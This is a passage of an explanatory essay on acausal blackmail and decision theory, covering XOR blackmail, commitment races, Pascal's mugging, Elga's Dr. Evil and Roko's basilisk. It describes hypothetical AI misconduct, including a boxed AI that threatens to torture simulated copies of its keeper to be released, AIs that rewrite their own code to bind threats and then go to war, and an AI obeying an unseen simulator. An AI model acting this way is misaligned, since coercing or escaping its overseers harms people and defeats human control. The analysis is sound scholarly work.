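Their calculation includes only one kind of mistake. A fallible blackmailer would also overlook some people who would have paid. Let e be the chance of a mistake, and suppose that it is the same for payers and refusers. A payer gets the letter with probability 1 − e and loses 1,000(1 − e) dollars on average. A refuser gets it with probability e and loses 1,000,000e. Refusing is the better policy when

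1,000,000e < 1,000(1 − e)

and so when e is below 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. More generally, if the demand is D and the punishment costs the target L, refusing is better when e is less than D / (D + L).

| Case | Demand | Loss from the punishment | Refusing is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 40% |
| Alice and Bob, if Alice threatens only those she expects to pay | $1,000 | $10,000 | 9.1% |
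| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| The same, with a demand of $1 | $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

An FDT agent therefore does not always refuse. It gives in when the demand is small, the punishment is severe and the threatener often misjudges people.

In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer's mistakes threaten her as much as they threaten the victim. If half of the people she considers would pay and half would refuse, she breaks even at an error rate of 1/1,001, the same rate at which refusing stops being the better policy. So a blackmailer who made enough mistakes to justify paying her would lose money by sending letters. But if 99% of people would pay, she could profit with an error rate of up to 9%, and the few refusers would do terribly. A policy of refusing works best when many other people share it.

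### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a different case in which EDT does worse than both its rivals. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes a letter asking her for $1,000. He sends it only if either the house is free of termites and she will pay on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she won't. The letter explains all this. The case is called XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or", the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".

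| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter comes, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | Letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 |

If the chance of termites is t, a homeowner who would refuse to pay loses 1,000,000t dollars on average. One who would pay loses that plus another 1,000(1 − t) dollars. With a 1% chance of termites, the refuser loses $10,000 on average and the payer loses $10,990. Being willing to pay doesn't make termites less likely. It only means that if the homeowner gets the letter, her house has no termites.

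An EDT agent pays anyway. Once the letter has arrived, paying would mean the house is sound, and refusing would mean it is infested. She would much rather learn that it is sound, even though her payment does nothing to the termites. The philosopher David Lewis called this fault "managing the news". More elaborate versions of EDT escape the smoking lesion problem by assuming that the agent knows her own inclinations, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this doesn't help here, because an EDT agent who knows she is going to pay still pays.

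CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, though for different reasons. A CDT agent reasons that paying can't change whether she has termites. An FDT agent reasons that her way of deciding affects in which cases she gets the letter, but not whether she has termites. If the house turns out to be infested, the CDT agent will say that paying would have left her with the letter, the termites and $1,000 less, while the FDT agent will say that if she had been someone who pays, she would never have received the letter.

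Paying loses far more than refusing in an earlier version of the problem, which involves larger sums and which Soares and Fallenstein call evidential blackmail. Their trading AI assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher sends a letter on the same terms, asking for $100 million. An AI that refuses loses $600,000 on average. An AI that pays loses $100.2 million on average, because it hands over $100 million in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal.

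The letter-writer in these cases can't release termites or start a scandal, so he isn't making a threat in the strict sense, yet he can still take money from an EDT agent. An agent with no power over its target might in principle do the same. But it would need a reputation for honesty, an excellent record of prediction and a letter that reaches the target, and an imagined superintelligence has none of these.

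### The victim who already has the letter

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and then published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He asks the reader to imagine having done something that would ruin them if it came out, and that a blackmailer will keep quiet about for a single payment of $1. He thinks anyone should obviously pay. He considers it irrelevant that a person who refuses would probably not have been threatened: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

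Schwarz adds two conditions to make the example fair. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent could end up in this position. The victim is certain that no similar blackmail will happen again, so refusing would not discourage future blackmailers. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only when the blackmailer misjudges fewer than about one person in a million, but Schwarz can stipulate that she is this accurate.

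One commenter replied that if the blackmailer is infallible, nobody who follows FDT ever gets the letter, so the case in which FDT does badly can't occur. If she is fallible, the commenter said, it can occur but is rarer than the cases in which FDT does well. Schwarz answered that he had meant the fallible version. He accepted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thought the right test was how well each theory's followers do in a given situation, however they came to be in it.

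In mechanical blackmail with an error rate of 0.09%, nine out of 10,000 refusers lose $1,000,000 each, and the other 9,991 lose nothing. If 10,000 payers all get letters, each loses $1,000. The refusers lose $9 million in total and the payers $10 million. Schwarz disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares because he is asking what one of the nine should do now that he has the letter, while they are asking which group it is better to belong to.

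Another defender, whom a commenter quotes under Schwarz's essay, tried to connect the two questions. The victim cannot tell from the story whether he is the real person or only the version of him that the blackmailer imagined while making her prediction. If he refuses, the defender argued, he is very probably the imagined version, and his refusal keeps the letter from reaching the real one. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. He thought he could see what the defender meant but found no argument that it should affect a rational choice.

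Schwarz also objects that FDT judges a refusal by situations in which the agent doesn't refuse. The agent counts refusing as good because it leads to a world without a letter, but in that world he never refuses anything. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

Schwarz offers another explanation of why refusing can seem right. A very proud man might rather bring his blackmailer down with him than submit to her. If he cares enough about this, CDT tells him to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows what he is like will leave him alone. Schwarz says that if he had to design an agent for a world like ours, he would choose a CDT agent that cares about others. A vengeful streak would protect it from blackmail about as well as FDT would.

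### When both sides commit

In these cases, the blackmailer studies her victims and threatens only those she expects to pay. A firm refuser is safe from her because her decision depends on his. She could remove that protection by committing, before she learns anything about him, to punish every refusal.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about, as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to throw out the wheel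 first, but if both do it at once, they crash.

Alice and Bob could end up in the same kind of contest, since successful blackmail and firm refusal are both stable outcomes for them. Whoever visibly commits first gets the outcome they prefer. If both commit without knowing that the other has, Alice presses the button and both lose.

According to Kokotajlo, who commits first depends on which commitments an agent has already learned about when it makes its own, not on which agent acts earlier in time. Alice starts running thirty years after Bob's choice, but she would still be first if he had known of her commitment and given in to it. Bob would be first if he ignored her and she read the record of his refusal before deciding anything.

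To commit first, Alice would have to do so before looking at what Bob did. That is risky because some people in his position may refuse whatever she does. If everyone else pays, she profits only when fewer than two thirds of people refuse. In mechanical blackmail, carrying out the threat costs the blackmailer much more, so committing blindly is unprofitable if even one person in a thousand firmly refuses.

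Kokotajlo's main worry is that advanced AIs might commit themselves before they have thought enough. He imagines two AIs that each decide to punish bullies severely. They differ slightly on what counts as bullying, because each uses a different mathematical definition of a fair bargain. Years later they meet, each sees the other's reasonable request as an attack, and they go to war.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could commit foolishly early because of the pressure to be first. The AIs would do better as a group if they all waited until they knew more, but each one gains by committing before the others do. To the objection that people rarely carry out threats that would also hurt themselves, he replies that an AI could bind itself more easily than a person, by changing its own code, and might have less reason to worry about retaliation or its reputation. He recalls a friend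 who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to do it.

It is unclear whether threateners or targets have the advantage. One contributor to the forum argued that the abstract problem is symmetrical, so any general proof that targets can protect themselves by committing could be turned into a proof that threateners can always defeat targets.

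### Yudkowsky's answer to an unfair demand

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who behave like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. In a comment reproduced in the AI Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk*, he considers a version of the Ultimatum Game in which two players have $10 to divide, and one threatens to leave both with nothing unless he gets at least $6. Yudkowsky thinks $5 each would be fair, so he would accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6.

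If he agreed exactly 5/6 of the time, the other player would average $5, the same as from a fair demand. If he agreed slightly less often, the unfair demand would earn a little less than the fair one. The same calculation works for larger demands.

| Demand | How often to agree | What the demander gets on average | What you get on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
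| $7 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help the demander, because your probability of accepting depends on how much he asks for, not on when he decided. Always refusing would also discourage unfair demands, but it would leave you with nothing whenever somebody made one. Under Yudkowsky's rule, you still get $3.32 on average when someone demands $6. The rule also does little harm to a player who sincerely believes that $6 is his fair share. He usually gets it, and averages only a few cents less than if he had asked for $5.

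In the same comment, Yudkowsky distinguishes demanding too much from what he calls inverting someone's utility function, which means working out what a target values and threatening to bring about the opposite. He wouldn't do this even to agents that did it to him. He guesses that adults in a society he invented for his fiction would teach children to destroy all such agents without using the agents' own methods against them, because nobody wants reality to fill up with such agents.

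The AI Alignment Forum applies this argument to the basilisk, which threatens people with torture because they hate torture, but notes that Yudkowsky was writing about commitment races. The argument gives bystanders a reason to oppose a blackmailer, so a blackmailer would face resistance from more than its victim. This would matter a good deal among many advanced agents of similar strength, but much less to the superintelligence in Roko's argument, which has no rivals. People could oppose that superintelligence only by not building it, as Roko recommended.

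### Giving in some of the time

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) extends Yudkowsky's rule from dividing money to threats in general. The target works out what the threatener would have got from a fair agreement, then gives in with a probability low enough that the threat earns slightly less than that on average.

Samin's example is a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 points in a crash. If only one swerves, he loses 1 point and the other gains 5. The drivers could fairly decide who swerves by tossing a coin, which would give each of them 2 points on average. If the other driver has committed to going straight, Samin would swerve 97% of the time. The other driver then averages 1.85 points (0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100), which is less than he would have averaged with the coin toss. Samin loses about 4 points on average, compared with 100 if he never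 swerved.

For Alice and Bob, the fair outcome is that nobody threatens anybody and each keeps $10,000. Alice's threat loses money if Bob pays less than a third of the time. He could pay 33% of the time and she would still be $5 worse off on average for having threatened him. In general, if a threatener gains G from compliance and spends c on punishing a refusal, threatening a target who pays with probability p is unprofitable when

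p < c / (G + c)

| Threatener | Gain from compliance | Cost of punishing | Highest chance of paying that makes the threat unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmailer | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Just over 99.9% |
| Alice | $1,000 | $500 | Just under one in three |
| An AI that can punish cheaply | 1,000,000 units | 1 unit | Just under one in a million |

The victim of mechanical blackmail could pay 999 times in 1,000 and still be a bad target, because publishing once would cost the blackmailer as much as 1,000 payments would bring her. Against an AI that can punish people while losing almost nothing itself, the rule is practically the same as never giving in. Samin also advises refusing outright if you know nothing about what the threatener stands to gain or lose.

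### Objections to the rule

Samin's rule discourages only threateners who respond to it. He imagines meeting a "stone", a player whose behaviour is fixed regardless of what anyone else will do. He recommends treating a stone with a threat written on it like any other threatener, so that people have no reason to throw more stones. In a later discussion, he accepted that an FDT agent should get out of the way of a boulder if nobody sent it and moving wouldn't bring further boulders. A clever threatener could exploit this by making itself look like a boulder, or by sending a mindless agent to deliver the demand. Defenders answer that an agent should give way only to natural boulders, not to ones somebody made to influence it, but it may be very hard to tell which is which.

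The rule is also hard to apply because threats can be difficult to tell from other proposals. A bank that repossesses houses when people stop paying their mortgages does so in its own interest, and ignoring it would not make it stop. Some readers wondered whether "I will reject anything below half" is itself a threat, since the speaker commits to acting against his own interests to influence the other side.

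If two players splitting $10 disagree by a dollar about what is fair, they lose little. But agents bargaining over thousands of things at once could disagree so much that most deals fail. They could adjust their ideas of fairness after each rejection, but an agent that does so can be exploited by someone who keeps insisting on more.

A critic of Yudkowsky's answer argued that threateners could reason exactly as refusers do. Just as a refuser holds firm because giving in would invite more threats, a threatener might hold firm because compromising would reduce its bargaining power. It might also avoid learning about its targets in case that weakened its resolve. When it finally punished someone at a loss, it would be following a policy that had looked profitable beforehand, so it need not be irrational.

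Wei Dai had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, without much progress. He said he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's solution for one particular game into a general theory, even informally. He thought there might be no elegant solution, and that advanced agents might just race as cleverly as they can while trading where they can. Yudkowsky agreed that there was some basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing what a solution should look like, not claiming to have derived one.

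Kokotajlo has become fairly hopeful that advanced AIs will handle such conflicts at least as well as people do, though he still considers the risk unacceptably high. He suggested that an AI could avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it had settled on a good way of bargaining. Yudkowsky had given Roko similar advice in 2010.

### A person who has made no commitment

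Someone worried about the basilisk might think he should have committed to refusing before he heard the argument, and that it is now too late. If FDT is correct, he didn't need to commit earlier.

A person frightened by an argument on the internet doesn't need FDT to have a reason to refuse. Schwarz's argument for paying applies to a victim who has already received the blackmail letter. This person's position is closer to that of a CDT agent before the blackmailer has made her prediction, and that agent would gladly pay to become someone who refuses. An AI that judged him decades from now would rely on evidence of what he was like, and his attitude today would be one of the ordinary causes of that evidence. If the AI punishes only people it thinks threats would have worked on, then even CDT gives him a reason to be someone on whom they don't work.

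This doesn't protect him from an AI that has bound itself to punish every refuser without looking. But he hasn't lost a commitment race to such an AI, because a target loses by learning of a commitment and giving in to it, and he has learned only that an AI might make one. If he gave in, he would be yielding to his own guess, which, like Bob's rumour about Alice, would be the same if the AI had made no commitment.

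People can't rewrite their own code, which may be just as well. Kokotajlo recalls that when he first learned about updateless reasoning, he resolved to follow it from then on. He is now glad he couldn't make that resolution binding. People can refuse unfair splits in the Ultimatum Game without a binding commitment, perhaps out of something like the pride Schwarz describes.

A frightened person also doesn't have to work out how often he can safely give in. He doesn't know how much a future superintelligence would gain from his help or lose by punishing him. Even if he knew, nobody can keep a resolution to give in one time in a million, so in practice he would just refuse.

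## Tiny probabilities, rival threats and the possibility of being a simulation

A person can be almost certain that a threat is empty and still feel that they ought to comply, because the punishment would be so terrible if they were wrong. The LessWrong member who started the January 2026 thread felt this way, and wrote that even a 1% chance of torture by a superintelligence was too high to be complacent about. Other people worry that a future AI might simulate people who are wondering whether to obey it, in which case someone wondering now may already be one of its simulations.

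### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in his *Pensées*, published posthumously in 1670, that it is prudent to believe in God. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and if he doesn't, they lose very little. Any chance above zero of an infinite gain outweighs a finite loss, so Pascal's wager favours belief however unlikely God seems.

Pascal's mugging doesn't rely on infinity. In Yudkowsky's 2007 version, a stranger demands five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill a vast number of people. The number is too large to write out even with every atom in the known universe. You assume he is lying, but if every life counts equally, even a minuscule chance that he is telling the truth seems to justify paying him.

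The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger points out that if there is one chance in 1,000 that he is honest, a return of 2,000 times the money would make it a good bet. Pascal answers that he finds such a large return even less likely. The mugger replies that for any probability above zero, some reward is big enough to make the bet a good one. He finally promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

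The mugger never gives Pascal any evidence. He only raises the offer, and he could do the same again tomorrow. Pascal would be safe if he believed each promise less in proportion to its size, but the ordinary rules of expected value don't require him to.

The argument for giving in to an acausal blackmailer has the same form. Suppose Bob thinks there are three chances in a million that an AI will punish him for refusing to pay $1,000, and that the punishment would be as bad as losing $10 billion. Refusing then costs him $30,000 on average, so he should apparently pay.

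The worried member didn't accept the comparison with a mugging. Hardly anyone expects a stranger to have magic powers, but many people expect somebody to build a superintelligence. This is a good reason to take superintelligence more seriously than the mugger, but it doesn't show which choice would be safer.

### Rival punishers

In the eighteenth century, Denis Diderot objected to Pascal's wager that an imam could make the same argument. If several possible gods each reward their own followers and punish the followers of the others, you can't decide which one to worship based on a small chance of an infinite reward. Philosophers call this the many-gods objection.

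A commenter in the January 2026 thread made the same objection to the mugging. The mugger might be a magical being who curses anybody foolish enough to pay him, and Pascal has no better reason to believe in the kind version than in this cruel one. The commenter thought it more plausible that the mugger would spend the money on a gun and come back to rob Pascal's house.

Another commenter invented rivals to the basilisk. Entity A tortures people who tried to prevent its existence. Entity B tortures people who didn't try to prevent A. Entity C tortures people who wasted their time thinking about any of this, and entity D gives them unlimited free ice cream.

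Bob's calculation left such rivals out. Let p be the chance that some agent will punish him if he refuses, and q the chance that some agent will punish him if he complies. Let H be the harm, which for now is the same in both cases, and K the cost of complying. Refusing costs him pH on average and complying costs him K + qH, so complying is better only if

(p − q)H > K

With K at $1,000 and H at $10 billion, the results are as follows.

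| Chance of punishment for refusing (p) | Chance of punishment for complying (q) | Average loss if Bob refuses | Average loss if Bob complies | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | None | $30,000 | $1,000 | Comply |
| 3 in a million | 2 in a million | $30,000 | $21,000 | Comply |
| 3 in a million | 2.95 in a million | $30,000 | $30,500 | Refuse |
| 2 in a million | 3 in a million | $20,000 | $31,000 | Refuse |

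Bob should pay only if p is larger than q by at least one in ten million. Nobody can estimate either number that precisely, or even say with confidence which is larger. Making the punishment worse doesn't help, because H multiplies the difference between p and q without changing its sign. If q is larger than p, a worse punishment is a stronger reason to refuse.

The two harms could also differ in size. As one commenter pointed out, some possible AIs might regret having been created. They might hate their existence more than other AIs value theirs. Bob would then have to compare p times one harm with q times the other, without knowing any of the four numbers.

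### Whether the probabilities cancel

The worried member agreed that these rivals were possible but thought them less likely than the basilisk. Far more people have heard of the basilisk, which might make it what the forum calls a Schelling point. Schelling noticed that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. When he asked people where they would try to meet a stranger in New York without arranging a place, many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. In the same way, a future AI and a frightened person might both settle on the best-known version of the threat.

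One critic answered that nobody has any idea what would stand out to a superintelligence. The critic added that a story's fame today would have very little effect on which AI people eventually build. The member conceded this, but thought the story might still influence how an AI chose to behave.

Another weakness of the comparison with Schelling's strangers is that they both want to meet, while Bob would rather the AI didn't find him. He therefore has no reason to look for the version of the threat they could both settle on.

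The member also argued that the basilisk argument is hard to reverse, because wanting to exist is a natural goal for an AI, while wanting the exact opposite of what another AI wants is strange and complicated. If one AI wanted to fill the universe with spherical planets made of water, we shouldn't expect another to want to get rid of them. But a rival doesn't need opposite goals, because, as the critic pointed out, making one AI more likely makes others less likely. An AI that lost its chance to exist because Bob helped a competitor would have as much reason to threaten Bob as the competitor had.

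The member replied that all the AIs that care nothing for people might act together, since each of them would trade human suffering for a better chance of existing. The critic saw no reason to expect such an alliance, because AIs with random goals would differ from each other as much as they differ from AIs that care about people. The critic guessed that AIs with roughly human values might be the largest group, because developers will be aiming for those values, while failed attempts could produce AIs with any values. Complying might also attract more threats, since other agents would learn that Bob gives in.

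Two participants estimated, without any data, how much obeying would reduce the danger. The member thought the difference was almost certainly more than one in 1,000. Another commenter guessed about one in ten billion, give or take a factor of 100, reasoning that an AI would need a good enough record of a person's brain to recreate them, would have to find this worthwhile, and would then have to prefer punishing them to every other use of its resources. With Bob's figures, obeying is worth at least $10 million by the member's estimate and $1 by the commenter's.

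Towards the end, the critic asked whether all this showed that we know too little to say what future blackmailers would want. The member agreed that it did, but denied that the probabilities therefore cancel. The member is right, because not knowing which of two probabilities is larger is different from knowing that they are equal.

*Cluelessness*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, discusses when we may treat unknown effects as cancelling out, and separates simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, we have no reason to think the unknown effects favour one option over another. For example, stopping to help someone across the road will slightly change the traffic and therefore countless later events, but we have no more reason to expect a disaster from helping than from walking on. Greaves defends ignoring such effects. In a complex case, we have specific reasons on each side and no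 way to weigh them.

Entities C and D belong to the simple kind, since nobody has a reason to expect either. The contest between the basilisk and its competitors looks more complex, because the member can give a reason for thinking p is larger and the critics can give reasons for thinking q is. Until Bob can tell which side is stronger, the size of the punishment gives him no reason to comply, though this doesn't prove that he should refuse.

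### Setting limits on stakes and probabilities

Some responses to the mugging would keep tiny probabilities from determining what Bob should do, so he wouldn't have to compare p with q. One is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If Bob counts nothing as worse than losing $100 million, he should never pay $1,000 because of a threat with less than one chance in 100,000 of being real. But he then has to stop caring how bad things get beyond the limit. If a year of torture already reaches it, he shouldn't pay even a cent to avoid a second year.

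Another response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in 100,000. But small risks add up. If a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing its operator each time it runs, an owner who ignores this risk every time should expect about ten deaths in ten million runs. Whether a risk falls below the threshold also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The chance that a particular AI will punish Bob might be below the threshold while the chance that at least one AI will is above it.

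The economist Robin Hanson suggested giving a low probability to any claim that puts you in an unusual position to affect huge numbers of other people. This rule works against Yudkowsky's mugger, who says that countless lives depend on your five dollars. Yudkowsky objected that the rule would also force you to reject such a claim even when the evidence for it was overwhelming. The rule does little to help Bob, because he is afraid of what will happen to himself.

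Setting no limit also causes a problem. Peter de Blanc argued in 2007 that if utility has no upper bound and an agent takes seriously every hypothesis a computer could represent, its expected utilities may not converge to any value. The agent then could not use them to decide whether to pay the mugger, or to make any other choice. Such limits would help only someone who thinks the chance of punishment is tiny, and the worried member did not think so.

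### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The argument that the target may be a simulation doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines Dr. Evil in a battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never issues false or misleading messages, sends him a letter explaining that it has built an exact duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading the letter. The Force will torture Dup unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

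Dr. Evil may not care what happens to any duplicates, but Dup would think the same thing and have the same memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind. Elga argues that the reader of the letter should therefore consider it equally likely that he is Dup or Dr. Evil, and should surrender. The reader's uncertainty about which of several identical-seeming observers he is is called self-locating uncertainty.

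The reasoning doesn't need a logical decision theory. If the reader is Dup, his refusal will cause his own torture, and a CDT agent cares about that as much as any other agent does.

Elga's general principle is that if several observers in the same world are in situations that feel exactly alike, each should consider themselves equally likely to be any of them. Because the principle is restricted to a single world, it applies only once you are sure that the duplicates exist. Without that restriction, you would have to think you were as likely as not to be a brain in a vat, simply because such a brain could have your experiences, and Elga calls that absurd.

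He defends it with a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, but it doesn't affect the duplication. When Al wakes, he is unsure whether he is Al or the duplicate, and how the coin landed. Elga makes three claims about what he should believe:

1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, the probability of heads would still be 10%.
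3. If he learned that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, the probability of heads would again be 10%.

The second claim implies that "Al and tails" is nine times as likely as "Al and heads". The third implies that "duplicate and tails" is also nine times as likely as "Al and heads". The two possibilities with tails are therefore equally likely.

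| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

The third claim is the controversial one. To support it, Elga imagines that the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, leaving the other in a coma. Whoever wakes is in the position the third claim describes. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads. But someone was going to wake with those memories however the coin landed, so Elga thinks the person who wakes has learned nothing about the coin.

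Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this assumes what Elga wants to prove. If Al started out 90% confident that he was Al, then on learning that only one of the two had woken, he should raise his probability of heads from 10% to 50%. It should stay at 10% only if he already thought the two identities equally likely. Elga told them that one could accept the third claim as a premise because it is plausible in its own right, but they don't find it plausible. They still consider equal probabilities a reasonable assumption, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he values his plan.

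### Weatherson's reply

Weatherson (2005) argues in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that Elga has confused risk with uncertainty. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. We have no comparable reason to give an exact probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks the question of who Al is resembles the nuclear case. Al could give "I am Al" and "I am the duplicate" the same range of probabilities, such as 20% to 80%, which would treat them alike without making either exactly 50%.

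To show how this undermines the third claim, Weatherson describes a gambler called Mack, who bets on one of six horses by rolling a fair die. Jane knows about the die but nothing about the horses. Before the race, she can put the chance that the die landed on two at one in six. Then she hears that Mack has won, so she knows the die landed on two if and only if horse two came first. Her opinion about the die is now as vague as her opinion about the horse. Al is in a similar position when he wakes, because the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

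Weatherson also argues that Elga's principle leads to strange results. In his example, Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. If it doesn't, he releases him for the time being, makes two duplicates, tells them the same story and rolls again. He keeps doubling the number of duplicates each round until he rolls a six and tortures everyone in that round. Based on the die, whoever is hearing the story has a one-in-six chance of torture. But Dr. Evil tortures the only Odysseus if the process stops after one roll, two of three if it stops after two, and four of seven if it stops after three. However long it lasts, he tortures more than half of them, so someone who is equally likely to be any of them seems to have a more than one-in-two chance of torture.

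The disagreement affects how bad the torture must be before Dr. Evil should surrender. Surrendering costs him his plan only if he is the real Dr. Evil, and refusing gets him tortured only if he is Dup. If each is 50% likely, he should surrender if he would mind the torture more than losing the plan. If his probability of being Dup ranges from 20% to 80%, surrender is better at every probability in the range only if he would mind the torture more than four times as much as losing the plan. If the range is 0% to 100%, no amount of torture makes surrender better at every probability.

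### The brain race

Elga admits that his conclusion makes him uncomfortable. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each having the same experiences as him, and arranging for any that surrendered to be tortured. When he read the letter, he would then probably be one of those brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by creating thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions.

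This "brain race" is the same problem as that of rival punishers, with numbers of copies in place of probabilities. If Dr. Evil has made 300 brains and the Force has made only Dup, the reader has 300 chances in 302 of facing torture for surrendering and one in 302 of facing it for refusing. If the Force replaces Dup with 3,000 brains, the chances become 300 in 3,301 for surrendering and 3,000 in 3,301 for refusing, so he should surrender. He can work out whether to surrender only if he knows how many copies each side has made.

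### The AI in the box

*The AI in a box boxes you*, a 2010 LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, describes an AI that makes the same kind of threat. The AI can communicate only through a text terminal, and it asks a man called Dave to let it out. When he refuses, it threatens to create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that it will put every copy in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and torture only those that decide not to release it. Then it asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

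If Dave knew that a million copies of him existed, Elga's principle would make him almost certain that he was one of them. But he has only the AI's claim that they exist, and the principle doesn't apply across different possible worlds. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the AI has done what it describes. He could divide that chance among himself and the copies, which makes the probability that he is a copy just under one in 1,000, no matter how many copies there are. The self-indication assumption instead gives more weight to worlds that contain more observers in his position, so with a million copies he would be 99.9% sure that he was one of them. A threatener who can name any number of copies would then have the same advantage over him as Pascal's mugger.

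Releasing the AI would also be very harmful if Dave is outside the box, because the AI has just shown that it is willing to torture millions of people to get its way, so K would be enormous in the formula for rival threats.

### A simulation that nobody has announced

Dr. Evil receives a truthful letter, and Dave reads text on a screen. Both messages arrive through a causal channel and specify the demand, the punishment and the existence of copies, whereas someone worried about the basilisk has received no such message.

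The forum post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* imagines a world whose inhabitants filled the universe with simulated people. Each simulated person wonders whether to create more people like himself, and suffers horribly if he decides not to. In the ordinary world, perhaps one person in 10,000 has ever considered this question, while in the imagined world nearly everybody has. Someone who notices that he is considering it should therefore multiply the odds that he lives in the imagined world by about 10,000.

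Multiplying the odds by 10,000 still leaves them low if they started low enough. If he first gave such a world one chance in a billion of being real, he should now give it about one in 100,000. The post also admits that any theory on which most minds have exactly his thoughts would get the same boost, which might lead him to conclude that nobody else exists. Its writer later doubted the argument, because each of the two worlds contains exactly one person who is him.

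Rival punishers are a problem here too, because a universe full of simulated people who suffer for deciding to create more simulated people would explain his thoughts just as well. The factor of 10,000 applies to both universes, so it doesn't help him decide which answer is safer.

The simulation argument also leaves the threatener's motive unexplained. A simulated Bob has a causal reason to obey, since the AI running the simulation can affect him. But money he pays inside the simulation can't help create an AI that already exists. The AI still needs the original Bob's choice to depend on its policy, and it would still do better to bluff. A commenter on a related proposal similarly argued that the simulated party can reason entirely causally, but setting up the simulation makes sense only if the simulator doesn't follow causal decision theory.

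### Porter's questions

More than fourteen years after Roko's post, the forum contributor Mitchell Porter complained that nobody had explained how a target could know enough to be blackmailed by a distant simulator. In his example, people on Earth build an AI called TOM. Somewhere else in the multiverse, a superintelligence called EGBERT has created a trillion simulations of TOM, although it has never had any contact with Earth. TOM comes to suspect this, decides that it is probably one of the simulations, and starts trying to please EGBERT. Porter asked three questions:

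1. How does TOM know that EGBERT exists?
2. How would TOM know what EGBERT wants?
3. Why should TOM obey EGBERT and not EGBERT-2, which also has a trillion simulated TOMs but wants something different from them?

If TOM believes in EGBERT because it thinks that every possible world exists, it should also believe in EGBERT-2 and countless others that make conflicting demands. TOM would also need to know whether simulated TOMs really outnumber ordinary ones. Porter accepted that if they do, TOM should take this into account, just as it would be reasonable to believe in Newcomb's predictor given good evidence of her accuracy. He objected to letting one unobserved agent influence TOM's decisions when there are so many others.

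The first question has a better answer for the basilisk than for EGBERT. The worried member of the January 2026 thread stressed that a future AI would share a planet with its targets, who can see that people are trying to build such an AI. On the second question, Bob can guess that an AI would want to exist, but he can't tell which AI his help would bring about, and he has no answer to the third question.

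One contributor answered Porter that TOM could infer what EGBERT wants from hints, as people do with someone who won't speak plainly. The contributor advised against trying, since stories about bargaining with demons almost never end well. Porter replied that hints would defeat the purpose. The original TOM can't receive any from a world it has no contact with, and a simulated TOM that received them would no longer have the same experiences as the original. The simulated TOM would know that it was in a simulation, and EGBERT would be threatening it in the ordinary way.

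## Whether imagined agents change what people do: the experiments

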